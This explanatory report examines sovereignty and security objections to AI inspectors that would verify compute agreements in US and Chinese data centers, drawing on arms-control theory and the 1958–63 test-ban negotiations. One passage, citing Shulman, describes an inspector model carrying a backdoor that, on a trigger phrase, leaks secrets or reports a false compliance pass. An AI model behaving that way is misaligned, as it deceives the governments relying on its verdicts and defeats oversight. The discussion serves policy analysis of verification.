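# Sovereignty and national-security objections to foreign-trusted AI inspectors in data centers

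## What is a foreign-trusted AI inspector, and what would it see?

A foreign-trusted AI inspector is an AI system that checks whether a data center complies with an international agreement, and whose reports a rival state accepts as honest. It is either installed in the data center or connected to it. Data centers hold the specialized chips on which companies train and run AI models. The host is the state or company whose facility is being inspected, and the verifying party is the state or international body that relies on the result. Researchers have proposed these inspectors mainly with the United States and China in mind, as a way to check limits on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day).

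A state that limits its own AI developers while a rival secretly carries on could end up at a strategic disadvantage. For that reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of methods that draws on 18 expert interviews, treats verification as potentially crucial to any agreement. But inspecting a data center could expose military work, trade secrets and customers' data. An AI inspector could in principle read all of this and report only whether the host kept the rules.

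### The agreement it would check

The objections to such a system are easier to test against a specific agreement, such as the one Daley (2026) describes in *Proving the Negative*. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on covered chips, and would prohibit any such run that was undeclared or unmonitored. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal parameters on large amounts of data. The computation it takes, usually counted in floating-point operations, is a rough guide to how capable the model will be.

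Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, presents the agreement as hypothetical. It sets no cap, so both countries could keep building larger models, and each would get some warning of what the other was doing. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would receive narrow reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, it would request managed access, an inspection under rules that let the host shield sensitive items while still showing whether it is complying.

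Daley's agreement works only if both governments value the warning, and a state that expects its lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to join. It would also need the cooperation of other countries that host chips, which Daley leaves out for simplicity. Still, it is much milder than the agreement proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which a coalition led by the same two countries would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research. Objections to inspection under Daley's rule would apply at least as strongly to that agreement.

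Daley's agreement contains no AI inspector, but one would fit most naturally between the host's records and the secretariat. The inspector would examine the records and send only its conclusions to the secretariat.

### One inspection, step by step

Daley gives no figure for the threshold, so this example uses 10^26 operations. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, would need about 69 million hours to reach the threshold. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need 29 days. Checking compliance is therefore largely a matter of accounting for how the chip-hours were used.

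The host first declares its chips and any run it plans above the threshold. The inspector then checks the declaration against chipmakers' production and sales records, which *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes to obtain from the leading suppliers. Without this check, a host could use chips that the inspector never sees. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), also advise tracking chips through the supply chain, which they expect to work better than searching for secret data centers.

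The inspector then reads records of what the chips did. Proposals differ on how much it should read. Each kind of data provides part of what the inspector needs to know and places a different burden on the host.

| Data | What it contributes | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | The upper limit on computation | How much computing power the state could mobilize |
| Job logs | Which jobs ran, on how many chips, for how long | The pace and order of a laboratory's experiments |
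| Network traffic | Signs that many chips worked on one job | The layout of the cluster and its bottlenecks |
| Code | What a job actually did | Training methods |
| Staff messages | Hints of runs that the logs omit | Plans, customers, government contracts |

Daley's list of what a monitor might request covers inventories, the connections between chips, utilization, network traffic and the training workload. The table's entry for staff messages comes from a proposal in AI Frontiers to put human inspectors inside AI companies with read-only access to internal communications, worklogs, code and data on chip use. "Trusted external AIs" could help the inspectors read this material. For a rule about the size of training runs, staff messages seem the least worthwhile item in the table to request, because they expose the most and give only indirect evidence of whether a run crosses the threshold.

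The inspector then has to judge what the chips were used for. Ordinary software can add up chip-hours, but it takes something closer to expertise to decide whether a job with an innocent label was part of a training run, or whether jobs in several buildings belonged together. The second problem is serious because Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. Physical traces help because large-scale training, unlike many other uses, needs fast connections among clusters of chips, as MIRI's *Summary* of their report explains. The inspector could also have a sample of the declared jobs rerun on hardware that both sides trust, to see whether the results match.

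The inspector can still use the number of unconfirmed chip-hours to judge whether the host could have completed an undeclared run. A run of the size in the example would be impossible with only 5 million unconfirmed chip-hours, but possible with 80 million.

The report that leaves the data center is short. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an AI that reads code and commands on site and issues a compliance verdict. Under Daley's rule, the verdict might be that no undeclared run crossed the threshold, or that the inspector could not confirm this, in which case the secretariat would ask for managed access. Daley points out that detection after a developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning, so the inspector would have to work during training rather than wait for an annual visit.

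The inspector would thus see a great deal, but very little of it would reach the verifying party. Anything that party learns beyond the verdict is collateral information. In the reference case, this could include which facilities support national-security work and how a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) organizes its most valuable process.

### Other ways of checking

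Satellites are the least intrusive option for the host because they need no access to its facilities. They are part of what arms-control specialists call national technical means, a state's own tools for remote monitoring. A large data center is hard to hide because it uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. But an image of the building cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

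Human inspectors are the established method for closer inspection. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans stayed for thirteen years, according to AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University. Each side relied on its own people, whereas both sides would have to trust the same AI inspector. Human inspectors also have the advantage that they could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, as Scher and Thiergart note.

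Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, observes that human inspectors perceive widely and can later recall what they saw, whereas programmers can write code that neither stores nor transmits anything beyond what the task requires. This is the main argument for using a machine inspector instead.

Chips could also attest to their own location or use. In one design, a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies shows roughly where it is. The chip signs its answers with a secret key, so a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. More ambitious designs attach a secure processor to each AI chip to record or restrict its activity. Experts disagree about whether such hardware could work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief, gives a range from two years and tens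 of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

An AI inspector would probably not work without some of these other methods, because a host that can forge the logs can mislead even an excellent inspector. The AI adds the ability to answer questions that no simple sensor can, such as whether a particular piece of code serves a permitted purpose.

### Why both sides must trust the same machine

The verifying government would worry that the inspector will report compliance when there is none, perhaps because the host government, which controls the building, has tampered with it. The verifying government's assurance that the equipment reports truthfully is called authentication. The host would worry that the inspector will leak secrets or damage its systems, perhaps because the other side designed it to. The host's assurance that it will do neither is called certification.

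Certification has worked for simpler equipment. The Open Skies Treaty, which allows observation flights over other members' territory, permits only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) draws on this precedent. But a large AI model is much harder to certify than a camera, whose few functions both sides can test.

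In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Carl Shulman, who researches advanced AI, explained that developers can train a model to behave normally until it meets a special input, such as a code phrase, and then act differently. Such a backdoor in an inspector would threaten either side, because it could make the inspector release secrets or report a false pass. Exchanging source code would not rule out backdoors. Shulman gave the example of Windows. If it contained backdoors for the CIA, Russian or Chinese agencies could search the code and still miss some of them.

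Harack favors machine inspectors over human ones partly because both sides can inspect a program down to the byte. This advantage holds for a short program with a narrow task but not for a neural network, whose behavior depends on vast numbers of parameters. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current techniques inadequate for reliably verifying the inner workings of frontier models to other parties.

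Authentication and certification can also conflict. The host will want to study the inspector thoroughly before letting it in, but the verifying party has reason to keep some of the inspector's methods secret. Harack notes that a party that knows a test in detail can prepare computations that pass it while defeating its purpose. Choosing who supplies the model is also difficult, because a state that leads in AI may refuse to hand over its best system, as Shulman pointed out, and a less advanced state may be unable to judge what it receives.

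The hardware the inspector runs on raises the same problem. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post on AI treaties, decades of talks between Washington and Moscow never produced a chip design that both trusted, although each side felt safe enough with its own. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system meant to work without mutually trusted chips. It controls how information moves throughout a check, from the host's servers to the final disclosure.

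### Where the idea comes from and how far it has got

The idea that AI might help police AI predates the current proposals. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that an agreement on advanced AI would require extremely intrusive monitoring of researchers and computers, and that early AI systems might make the problem tractable. But they had in mind one-sided enforcement rather than mutual inspection. A power that gained a decisive advantage from such systems might use them to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

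Shulman's 80,000 Hours interview came closer. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked how the United States and China could both come to trust the same model. They discussed AI advisers and the auditing of models, but not an inspector in a data center. The interview is the second part of a long discussion. The first part, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), was published on 27 June 2024.

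In November of that year, Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested that a mutually trusted AI system could evaluate a country's models without revealing sensitive details. They listed AI-enabled verification among the mechanisms that "have not received significant attention previously" and said it would need favorable developments in AI technology. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published what seems to be the clearest early statement of the on-site inspector idea, though earlier versions may exist.

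The idea has had little detailed work since. MIRI's *Summary* (March 2026) still covers AI-enabled methods in a single sentence. The wider field of AI verification is also small. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports on a workshop of about 40 people that he describes as the first of its kind. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that Harack co-wrote, is fairly optimistic about checking data centers within a few years if governments make a serious effort, but the scheme it outlines relies on special-purpose hardware and a jointly verified data center.

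As of December 2026, the foreign-trusted AI inspector remains a proposal. The works that discuss AI inspectors, the latest from August 2026, mention no government that has accepted one. Political interest has grown faster than the technology. AI Frontiers reports that on 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

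Governments and companies could refuse such an inspector on four grounds. The most obvious is espionage, since equipment inside a rival's data center might collect or transmit more than its verdict on compliance. A related worry is military exposure, because some clusters run defense and intelligence work alongside commercial jobs. Developers would also object that the code and logs needed to prove compliance reveal how they build their models, which is a trade secret. The fourth ground is the difficulty of winning approval at home. Daley expects domestic opponents to treat any remaining doubt about compliance as a reason to demand stricter checks, which require deeper access to the host's secrets.

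## Why does checking compliance also reveal secrets?

A host that complies fully may still refuse inspection, because the access that confirms its compliance can also show a rival where it is weak, even if the inspectors follow the rules. Political scientists call this the transparency–security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it is the main reason states rarely limit their arms, even when a limit would leave both sides better off.

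Between the world wars, the great powers discussed limits on armies and air forces, which they could not verify without inspection because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far some British stocks of war material had run down. Britain had guaranteed France against German attack, and the French might have stopped believing the guarantee if they learned of the shortages. The talks produced no limits on land or air forces. The same powers did limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could check compliance.

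Coe and Vaynman find the same obstacle in Iraq's dealings with weapons inspectors and in the Cold War. Other scholars, including Nancy Gallagher, give more weight to domestic politics. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), does too, arguing that leadership changes and unrest can make agreements possible. A weapon's danger alone does not seem to make states accept inspectors, since AMC Insights found only a partial link between how risky a weapon is and how intensively states verify limits on it.

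### Coe and Vaynman's model

In the model, state A monitors state B, which may arm. In Daley's agreement, A would be the verifying government, B would be the host, and arming would mean an undeclared training run above the threshold.

In each of the game's many periods, A either takes a costly action against B, such as an attack or an arms build-up, or proposes how to divide what they are disputing. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it also decides whether to invest in arming, which costs k and succeeds with probability λ. A then receives a signal. If B has invested, the signal shows this with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. Openness can also improve A's prospects in a conflict or arms race and worsen B's.

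Without an agreement, B arms and stays closed because openness would leave it weaker in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman explain in their online appendix that B is not trying to hide its arming, which A already expects.

An agreement with monitoring has to meet two requirements. In simplified notation, the transparency requirement is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

The left-hand side is B's expected loss from cheating, which is the surplus S that the agreement creates multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected. The right-hand side is B's expected gain. N is the value B would get from a conflict once it had armed, P is what it would get if A caught and punished it, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The condition sets a minimum for τ.

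The security requirement is:

1 + δM(τ) + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M(τ) is the value A would get from a conflict after monitoring B at level τ, and C is the value B can expect without an agreement. The left-hand side adds what A could get by exploiting B's secrets to what B could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming. The right-hand side is the total value A and B have to divide. If the left-hand side is larger, no division can keep both of them in the agreement. M rises with access, so this condition sets a maximum for τ. An agreement with monitoring is possible only if the minimum τ is no higher than this maximum.

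If monitoring revealed nothing useful in a conflict, an acceptable agreement would always exist, however strong the temptation to cheat. This result is the best theoretical argument for an AI inspector, because an inspector that truly reported only a verdict on compliance would come close to meeting that condition.

The model leaves out false alarms, though an inspector reading ambiguous logs would probably raise some. It therefore makes inspection look more favorable than it would be in a data center. Coe and Vaynman expect a modest rate of false alarms to make little difference, but a high rate would make agreement harder, since a state might comply and still be punished.

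Washington and Beijing would also each be both host and verifying party. According to the appendix, a mutual agreement is possible in this case if the most one side could get by breaking it, plus the most the other could get, is no more than the total they have to divide. A side could break the agreement, for example, by closing its own sites first and then exploiting what the other has revealed.

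### An illustrative example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each government values the agreement at 20 points. The host would gain 30 points from an undeclared run that escaped detection, and would lose the 20 points if the inspector caught it. Once the chance of detection reaches 60 percent, the host can no longer expect to gain by cheating.

Access runs from level 0 to level 10. Satellites and other outside sources give a 20 percent chance of detection, and each level of access adds 8 percentage points. Each level also exposes secrets that the verifying government could use if it abandoned the agreement. That government will stay in the agreement as long as the secrets are worth no more than 20 points. They are worth 2.5 points per level if the data center holds few secrets unrelated to the agreement, and 5 if it holds many.

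| Access level | Chance of detection | Value of exposed secrets (few) | Value of exposed secrets (many) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 52% | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 60% | 12.5 | 25 |
| 8 | 84% | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 100% | 25 | 50 |

If the host has few secrets, any level from 5 to 8 is acceptable. If it has many, it cannot safely go beyond level 4, but the verifying government needs at least level 5. No level is then acceptable to both governments, so they lose an agreement that each valued at 20 points.

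A small improvement could make it workable. If better satellites raised the starting chance of detection from 20 to 30 percent, level 4 would be enough. Level 5 would also be enough if filtering cut the value of the exposed secrets by a fifth.

### Missile silos, biotechnology and AI clusters

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access to detect a violation when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

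| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos, from 1970 | High | Low | US–Soviet limits, at first without inspectors |
| Biotechnology, from 1953 | Low | High | A weapons ban with no verification system |
| AI training clusters | Mixed: large sites are visible, their workloads are not | High | None |

When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space rockets, which made them hard to tell apart. The United States therefore asked for inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles stood in hardened silos that looked nothing like a space-launch site, and the two sides agreed on limits without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to reconnaissance satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles themselves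 had become easier to recognize, citing a 1971 US intelligence estimate. In both accounts, agreement became possible when the verifying side needed less access.

Civilian biotechnology is much harder to distinguish from weapons work. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, as Daley notes, so inspectors would have to examine a large civilian industry and its trade secrets. This is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. Another, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, is that the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously.

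Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join biotechnology in what they call the "dead zone", where inspectors need deep access but that access exposes too much. Any signs of military use would be deep in a system's code, and AI will be part of many other military and commercial systems. But their forecast concerns military uses of AI rather than the size of training runs, and their data set leaves out components such as microprocessors. The forecast is therefore weak evidence against Daley's rule, which requires any run above the threshold to be declared, whether or not it is military. Under that rule, the inspector would still have to recognize training, but would not have to work out what the model was for.

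Integration is the bigger difficulty, since commercial and intelligence work may share a cluster. Civilian and military nuclear enrichment also look alike, but an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces, which helps explain why governments accepted intrusive inspection there. Large AI clusters are not isolated in this way. Under Daley's rule, they are perhaps closest to warships and combat aircraft, which outsiders can recognize but which have many uses. States did limit those weapons, and checked compliance through their own intelligence or through inspections tightly restricted in place and time.

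### What a rival could learn from compute records

If the logs showed 80,000 chips moving from customer work to a single training job within two days, a rival would learn how fast the host country could mobilize its computing power in a crisis. If they showed large jobs stopping whenever one network link failed, a saboteur would know which link to attack. The dates and sizes of successive jobs would show how often a laboratory runs experiments and when it is preparing to scale one up. Jobs that run only in certain buildings, or under unusual access rules, could point to defense or intelligence customers even if the logs omit their names.

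Summarizing the records would not remove all of this risk. Daley points out that even a series of aggregate reports could reveal the pace of experiments, and that a rival could combine them with satellite images and data on power use, hiring and publications. The rival could also store the reports and analyze them again later with better AI. A cautious host would therefore judge the risk by what future systems might infer.

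Some of the exposure is unavoidable. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying (2021)*, an earlier article by Vaynman, calls the trade-off "immutable" when the information needed to verify compliance is itself the secret. A list of military bases, for example, is also a list of targets. In the reference case, this applies most clearly to the advance declarations, because each government joins to get warning of large runs. The chip inventory, which also measures national capacity, is a borderline case. Job schedules, bottlenecks and customers' identities are easier to protect because the verifying government does not need them.

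Technical checks face the same tension between verification and secrecy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how well a verifier can limit hidden computation by measuring a cluster's electricity use. With power readings and a check on the numerical precision of the declared work, the verifier gets only a loose worst-case limit. It can tighten that limit by rerunning declared work or reading the numbers the chips processed, but those checks would also bring it closer to a laboratory's data and models.

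### Does the feedback loop have to close?

Daley argues that these problems reinforce one another. A host that fears spying restricts the data it provides. This leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents use to demand stricter checks, and those checks increase the host's fear of spying. AI speeds up this loop because the analysis that can spot an undeclared run in sparse data can also extract more secrets from the same data, so a better monitor could make agreement harder.

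Better analysis need not rule out an agreement. If, in the example with few secrets, it doubled both the detection gained from each level of access and the value of the secrets exposed, the verifying government would need only level 2.5, while the host could safely allow level 4. An agreement would become impossible only if the growth factor for the value of the exposed secrets were more than 1.6 times the growth factor for detection.

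Better analysis may eventually help a rival more than it helps an inspector. Once an inspector can account for nearly every chip-hour, further improvements add little assurance, but a rival can keep finding new uses for old records. Better AI may also help a host hide a run, and more efficient training may let a developer reach a dangerous capability below the threshold. Either development would push the verifying government to ask for more access.

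The 1963 test-ban talks, in which Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections to allow, fit Daley's account fairly well, but the talks on intermediate-range missiles do not. In the missile talks, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later asked for access to a single Soviet missile factory, and the two sides reached a treaty.

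Negotiators of AI agreements could look for similar ways to need less access. Better detection from outside would help most, because it adds assurance without exposing anything inside the data center. *How to Catch a GPU (2026)* suggests that facilities with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips can be detected. That figure comes from a single analysis and does not show whether smaller sites could escape detection, such as 5,000-chip sites that could jointly carry out a large run.

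The governments could also raise the threshold. At 10^27 operations, ten times the figure used earlier, a run on 100,000 chips would take more than nine months, leaving more time to detect it. But the governments would get less warning, because developers could train more capable models without declaring them. AMC Insights favors a different compromise, in which AI rules would rely on a larger number of checks rather than more intrusive ones.

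Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability, in which the monitoring system would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host could verify what the system had collected, kept and disclosed. He expects this to slow the loop but not fully break it, and regards it as unproven against a determined state. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors (2026)* offers one possible component, a way to record evidence of chip use without a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still need a separate way to determine from that evidence whether the host had complied.

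Coe and Vaynman consider a third party that has all the access it needs but reveals only whether the host has complied. This would in principle avoid the trade-off entirely, but a government may fear that the third party will hide evidence of cheating, or that a rival will infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. An AI inspector would be a third party of this kind, and it would solve the problem only if both governments believed that neither could corrupt it.

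## Why did the Soviet Union resist inspection in the test-ban talks?

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. By early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year on its territory, the United States wanted seven, and neither gave way. The treaty they signed that August banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could watch for violations from outside the other's territory. The talks also produced the closest precedent for an AI inspector, a sealed automatic instrument that would have stood on Soviet soil and recorded evidence for a rival government.

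### Control without disarmament

The Soviet Union had objected to inspection without disarmament since before the test-ban talks. In June 1946 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The United States would hand over control of its own atomic activities in stages, as the authority's inspection system came into effect. Five days later Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order for the Soviet Union, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and methods of enforcement afterwards. According to *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without control, while the Soviets thought control without disarmament amounted to espionage. Semyon Tsarapkin, who led the Soviet delegation in the test-ban talks, compared the Western approach to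 arguing about how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods.

Soviet suspicion of inspection had some basis. In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal, under which each country's aircraft would have photographed the other's territory to reduce the fear of surprise attack. According to SIPRI, the fear was genuine. But the United States then had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and lacked accurate information about where to aim them. The photographs would have supplied that information.

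The Soviet Union changed its position on international control of a nuclear test ban twice between 1955 and 1957. It proposed a supervised ban in May 1955, but by the end of that year it denied that a ban needed any international control. It accepted control again in June 1957. Clemens and Griffiths (1965) note in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* that Khrushchev still called inspection scientifically unnecessary when he agreed to it.

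### What seismometers could not settle

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to work out how to monitor compliance with a test ban. An explosion in the air can be detected by its sound, radio signals and radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion traps its debris, so distant monitors can detect only its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

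The experts' main test for telling explosions from earthquakes was the direction of the first ground movement. An explosion pushes the ground outward on every side, while an earthquake pushes it toward some stations and pulls it away from others. The experts wanted at least five well-placed stations to record that first movement clearly. A small explosion produces a weak signal, and background noise can hide the first movement. The stations' records then show that an event occurred and roughly where, but not whether it was an explosion or an earthquake.

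*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account of the conference written for the CIA, describes how the two sides agreed on a network of stations. To identify explosions down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT), the Western scientists wanted about 650 stations worldwide and the Soviets proposed 100. The West then suggested aiming for five kilotons, which it estimated would require 160 to 170 stations. The Soviets estimated 130 but eventually accepted the Western figure. Between 15 and 20 of the stations would be in the Soviet Union, each with a staff of 30 or more.

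Even this network would leave 20 to 100 events of five kilotons or more unidentified each year. A government could always claim that a deep explosion had been an earthquake, so the experts agreed that inspectors would have to visit the site. They would search the area for recently used tunnels or mine shafts and for signs of the supplies and instruments needed for a test. If suspicion was strong, they might have to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

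The technical agreement weakened in January 1959, when the United States presented data from new underground tests in Nevada, which indicated that explosions produced smaller signals than the experts had assumed. The estimated number of unidentified earthquakes on the world's continents equivalent to five kilotons or more rose to 1,500 a year, or 300 with better equipment. Soviet scientists called the tests unscientific and accused the Americans of misrepresenting the results.

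American physicists also suggested that a country that cheated could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method they called decoupling. In May 1960 the Soviet delegation at a meeting on seismic research refused to run experiments on it. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) interprets this as a sign that the Soviet scientists could not contemplate experiments that might prove the control system unable to police some explosions without radical changes.

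### From twenty against three to seven against three

At first Moscow wanted what amounted to a veto over each inspection. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, suggested a fixed number of visits a year, and in April 1959 Khrushchev offered to drop the veto if the two sides agreed on such a quota. A quota would let the host limit its exposure in advance, and the verifying party would not need permission for each visit.

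| Date | Soviet position on yearly inspections | Western position |
|---|---|---|
| April 1959 | A fixed quota, number unstated | Britain suggests a fixed quota |
| July 1960 | 3 | 20 |
| November 1961 | None | 12 to 20 |
| Late 1962 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10 |
| March 1963 | 3 | 7 |

The American figure of twenty visits came from a plan to sample about a fifth of the unidentified events. When Tsarapkin announced the Soviet figure of three on 26 July 1960, he instead argued that more visits would be unnecessary and would jeopardize Soviet security.

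By then the best chance of an agreement had probably passed. In the spring of 1960 the two sides had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban larger underground tests and suspend smaller ones. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the Paris summit collapsed two weeks later. Eleven days after the summit was due to open, Tsarapkin announced that the Soviet Union would have no seismic research program.

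In 1961 the Soviet Union gradually withdrew its consent to inspection. In March it demanded that three administrators, each with a veto, run the control organization instead of one neutral official. At the Vienna summit in June it argued that inspecting a test ban would be espionage without general disarmament. It resumed nuclear testing on 1 September, and on 28 November it proposed a ban with no inspections.

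The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, called inspection an entirely political problem when he met the American negotiators in a Geneva hotel room in August 1962, according to the delegation's cable to the U.S. State Department, *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16*. He implied that some events would stay unidentified every year and urged the Americans to accept the risk. When they offered to send scientists to Moscow, he declined on the grounds that technical findings could have no bearing on a political decision. Eight nonaligned countries had proposed inspections at the host's invitation, and Kuznetsov insisted that the Soviet government must be free to withhold that invitation.

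After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union again agreed to inspection. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. In a second letter, on 7 January 1963, he said he still thought inspection unnecessary and had agreed to it only to remove the remaining differences.

### Did the Americans hint at a lower number?

Khrushchev seems to have believed that his offer met the American terms. He wrote that Arthur Dean, the chief US negotiator, had told Kuznetsov that Washington might accept two to four inspections. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the only range Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Kennedy added that he had hoped the Soviet side would make a matching move.

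Kuznetsov repeated the claim at Geneva in February 1963, this time with three inspections and three automatic stations. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, denied it in detail. By his account, it was Kuznetsov who asked, in late October 1962, whether the United States could accept two or three inspections. Dean replied "emphatically no", but added that the Americans would be reasonable if the Soviets accepted obligatory inspection. In early November Kuznetsov read him a memorandum from Khrushchev that allowed two or three at most, and reminded Dean that he had spoken of a "small" number. Dean then explained that he meant eight to ten.

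Dean was defending himself and wanted his letter in the conference record. His version of the number is still the more likely one, since the Soviet figure had been three in 1960. But his words could sound to a hopeful listener like a concession, and he gave no number until November. If Khrushchev sincerely thought he was accepting an American offer, Washington's request for more inspections would have looked like bad faith.

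### The terms of a visit

The United States reduced its demand to seven inspections early in 1963 and attached detailed terms. Its delegate Charles Stelle read them out on 13 March, and the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963) includes them.

The inspecting side would choose which seismic event to inspect, after submitting data from at least four seismic stations to show where it had happened. Inspectors could search an ellipse of up to 500 square kilometers around that point, on foot, from low-flying aircraft and below ground. Seven visits a year would have opened at most 3,500 square kilometers, or about one part in 6,400 of Soviet territory. A team in the Soviet Union would include about fourteen American and British experts, with the rest from countries outside both alliances. The host could send an equal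 number of observers with the team.

The host could also exclude a sensitive defense installation from the search, but it would have to report the exclusion. The inspecting side could then search the rest of the area or cancel the visit without it counting against the quota. Abusing the right to exclude sites would be grounds for leaving the treaty. Kennedy had already offered precautions to keep inspectors from spying on their way to the site.

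These terms addressed much of what Moscow said it feared, but Stelle reported that Moscow had not replied to them. The two sides were repeating their disagreement of 1946 on a smaller scale. The Soviet bloc wanted to settle the number first, and a Czechoslovak delegate called discussion of the details "academic" until that was done. Stelle quoted Secretary of State Dean Rusk's question, "the number of what?"

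### The black boxes

Both sides hoped that automatic seismic stations would reduce the need for visits, but their leaders gave different accounts of who had proposed the idea. Khrushchev described it as a British proposal that the United States had accepted. Kennedy had heard that it was a Soviet proposal, which some American scientists had discussed as private individuals. The discussion took place in London in September 1962 at Pugwash, a series of conferences where scientists from both blocs met unofficially. British Pugwash (2025) credits the idea to American and Russian scientists jointly. In March 1959, an official American panel had made a similar recommendation for unattended detectors to supplement the staffed posts.

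Khrushchev offered three stations and named the locations. Kennedy objected that all three lay outside the most active earthquake zones, so they would help detect events but do little to identify them as earthquakes. He wanted several near Kamchatka and several near Tashkent, and suggested that stations in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan could reduce the number on Soviet soil. Khrushchev agreed to move two of his three. By March the United States was asking for seven stations as well as seven inspections.

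The American design tried to address both sides' doubts about the equipment. All three governments would agree on the station's specifications, and the verifying side would supply sealed recorders and some sealed instruments. Its technicians and staff from an international commission would collect the records and check the equipment up to eight times a year. Kennedy had earlier suggested that visitors set up portable seismometers at the same site, which would have shown whether the fixed instruments were reading correctly. These measures gave the verifying side a way to authenticate the data.

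The design included a second, identical recorder outside the station for the host's certification. Host personnel would read it perhaps once a week and send the data to the commission. The host would therefore know what the station had recorded, and the verifying side could later compare the data it had received with the sealed copy.

Unattended seismic stations could not replace on-site inspections. They could shorten the list of suspicious events, but they could not collect a radioactive sample or find a tunnel, so a government could still deny a test. The 1959 panel thought that unattended stations 170 kilometers apart could identify about 98 percent of one-kiloton events in earthquake zones, but neither government proposed a network nearly that dense in 1963. Foreigners would also have had to visit the stations to service them. If the limit of eight service visits applied to each station,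 seven stations could have brought 56 visits a year, eight times the number of inspections in dispute. Those visits would, however, have been to fixed places that the host had approved.

### A treaty without inspectors

In April 1959 the West first proposed a ban that left out underground tests, and it repeated the offer in 1960, 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. Relations improved after Kennedy's speech at American University in June, and negotiators initialed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 25 July.

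The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and each side relied on its own national technical means to check compliance. It allowed underground tests, so neither inspections nor black boxes were necessary. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, consider the treaty a public health success because it ended atmospheric testing by the two superpowers, but argue that it also contributed to the arms race by making underground tests routine.

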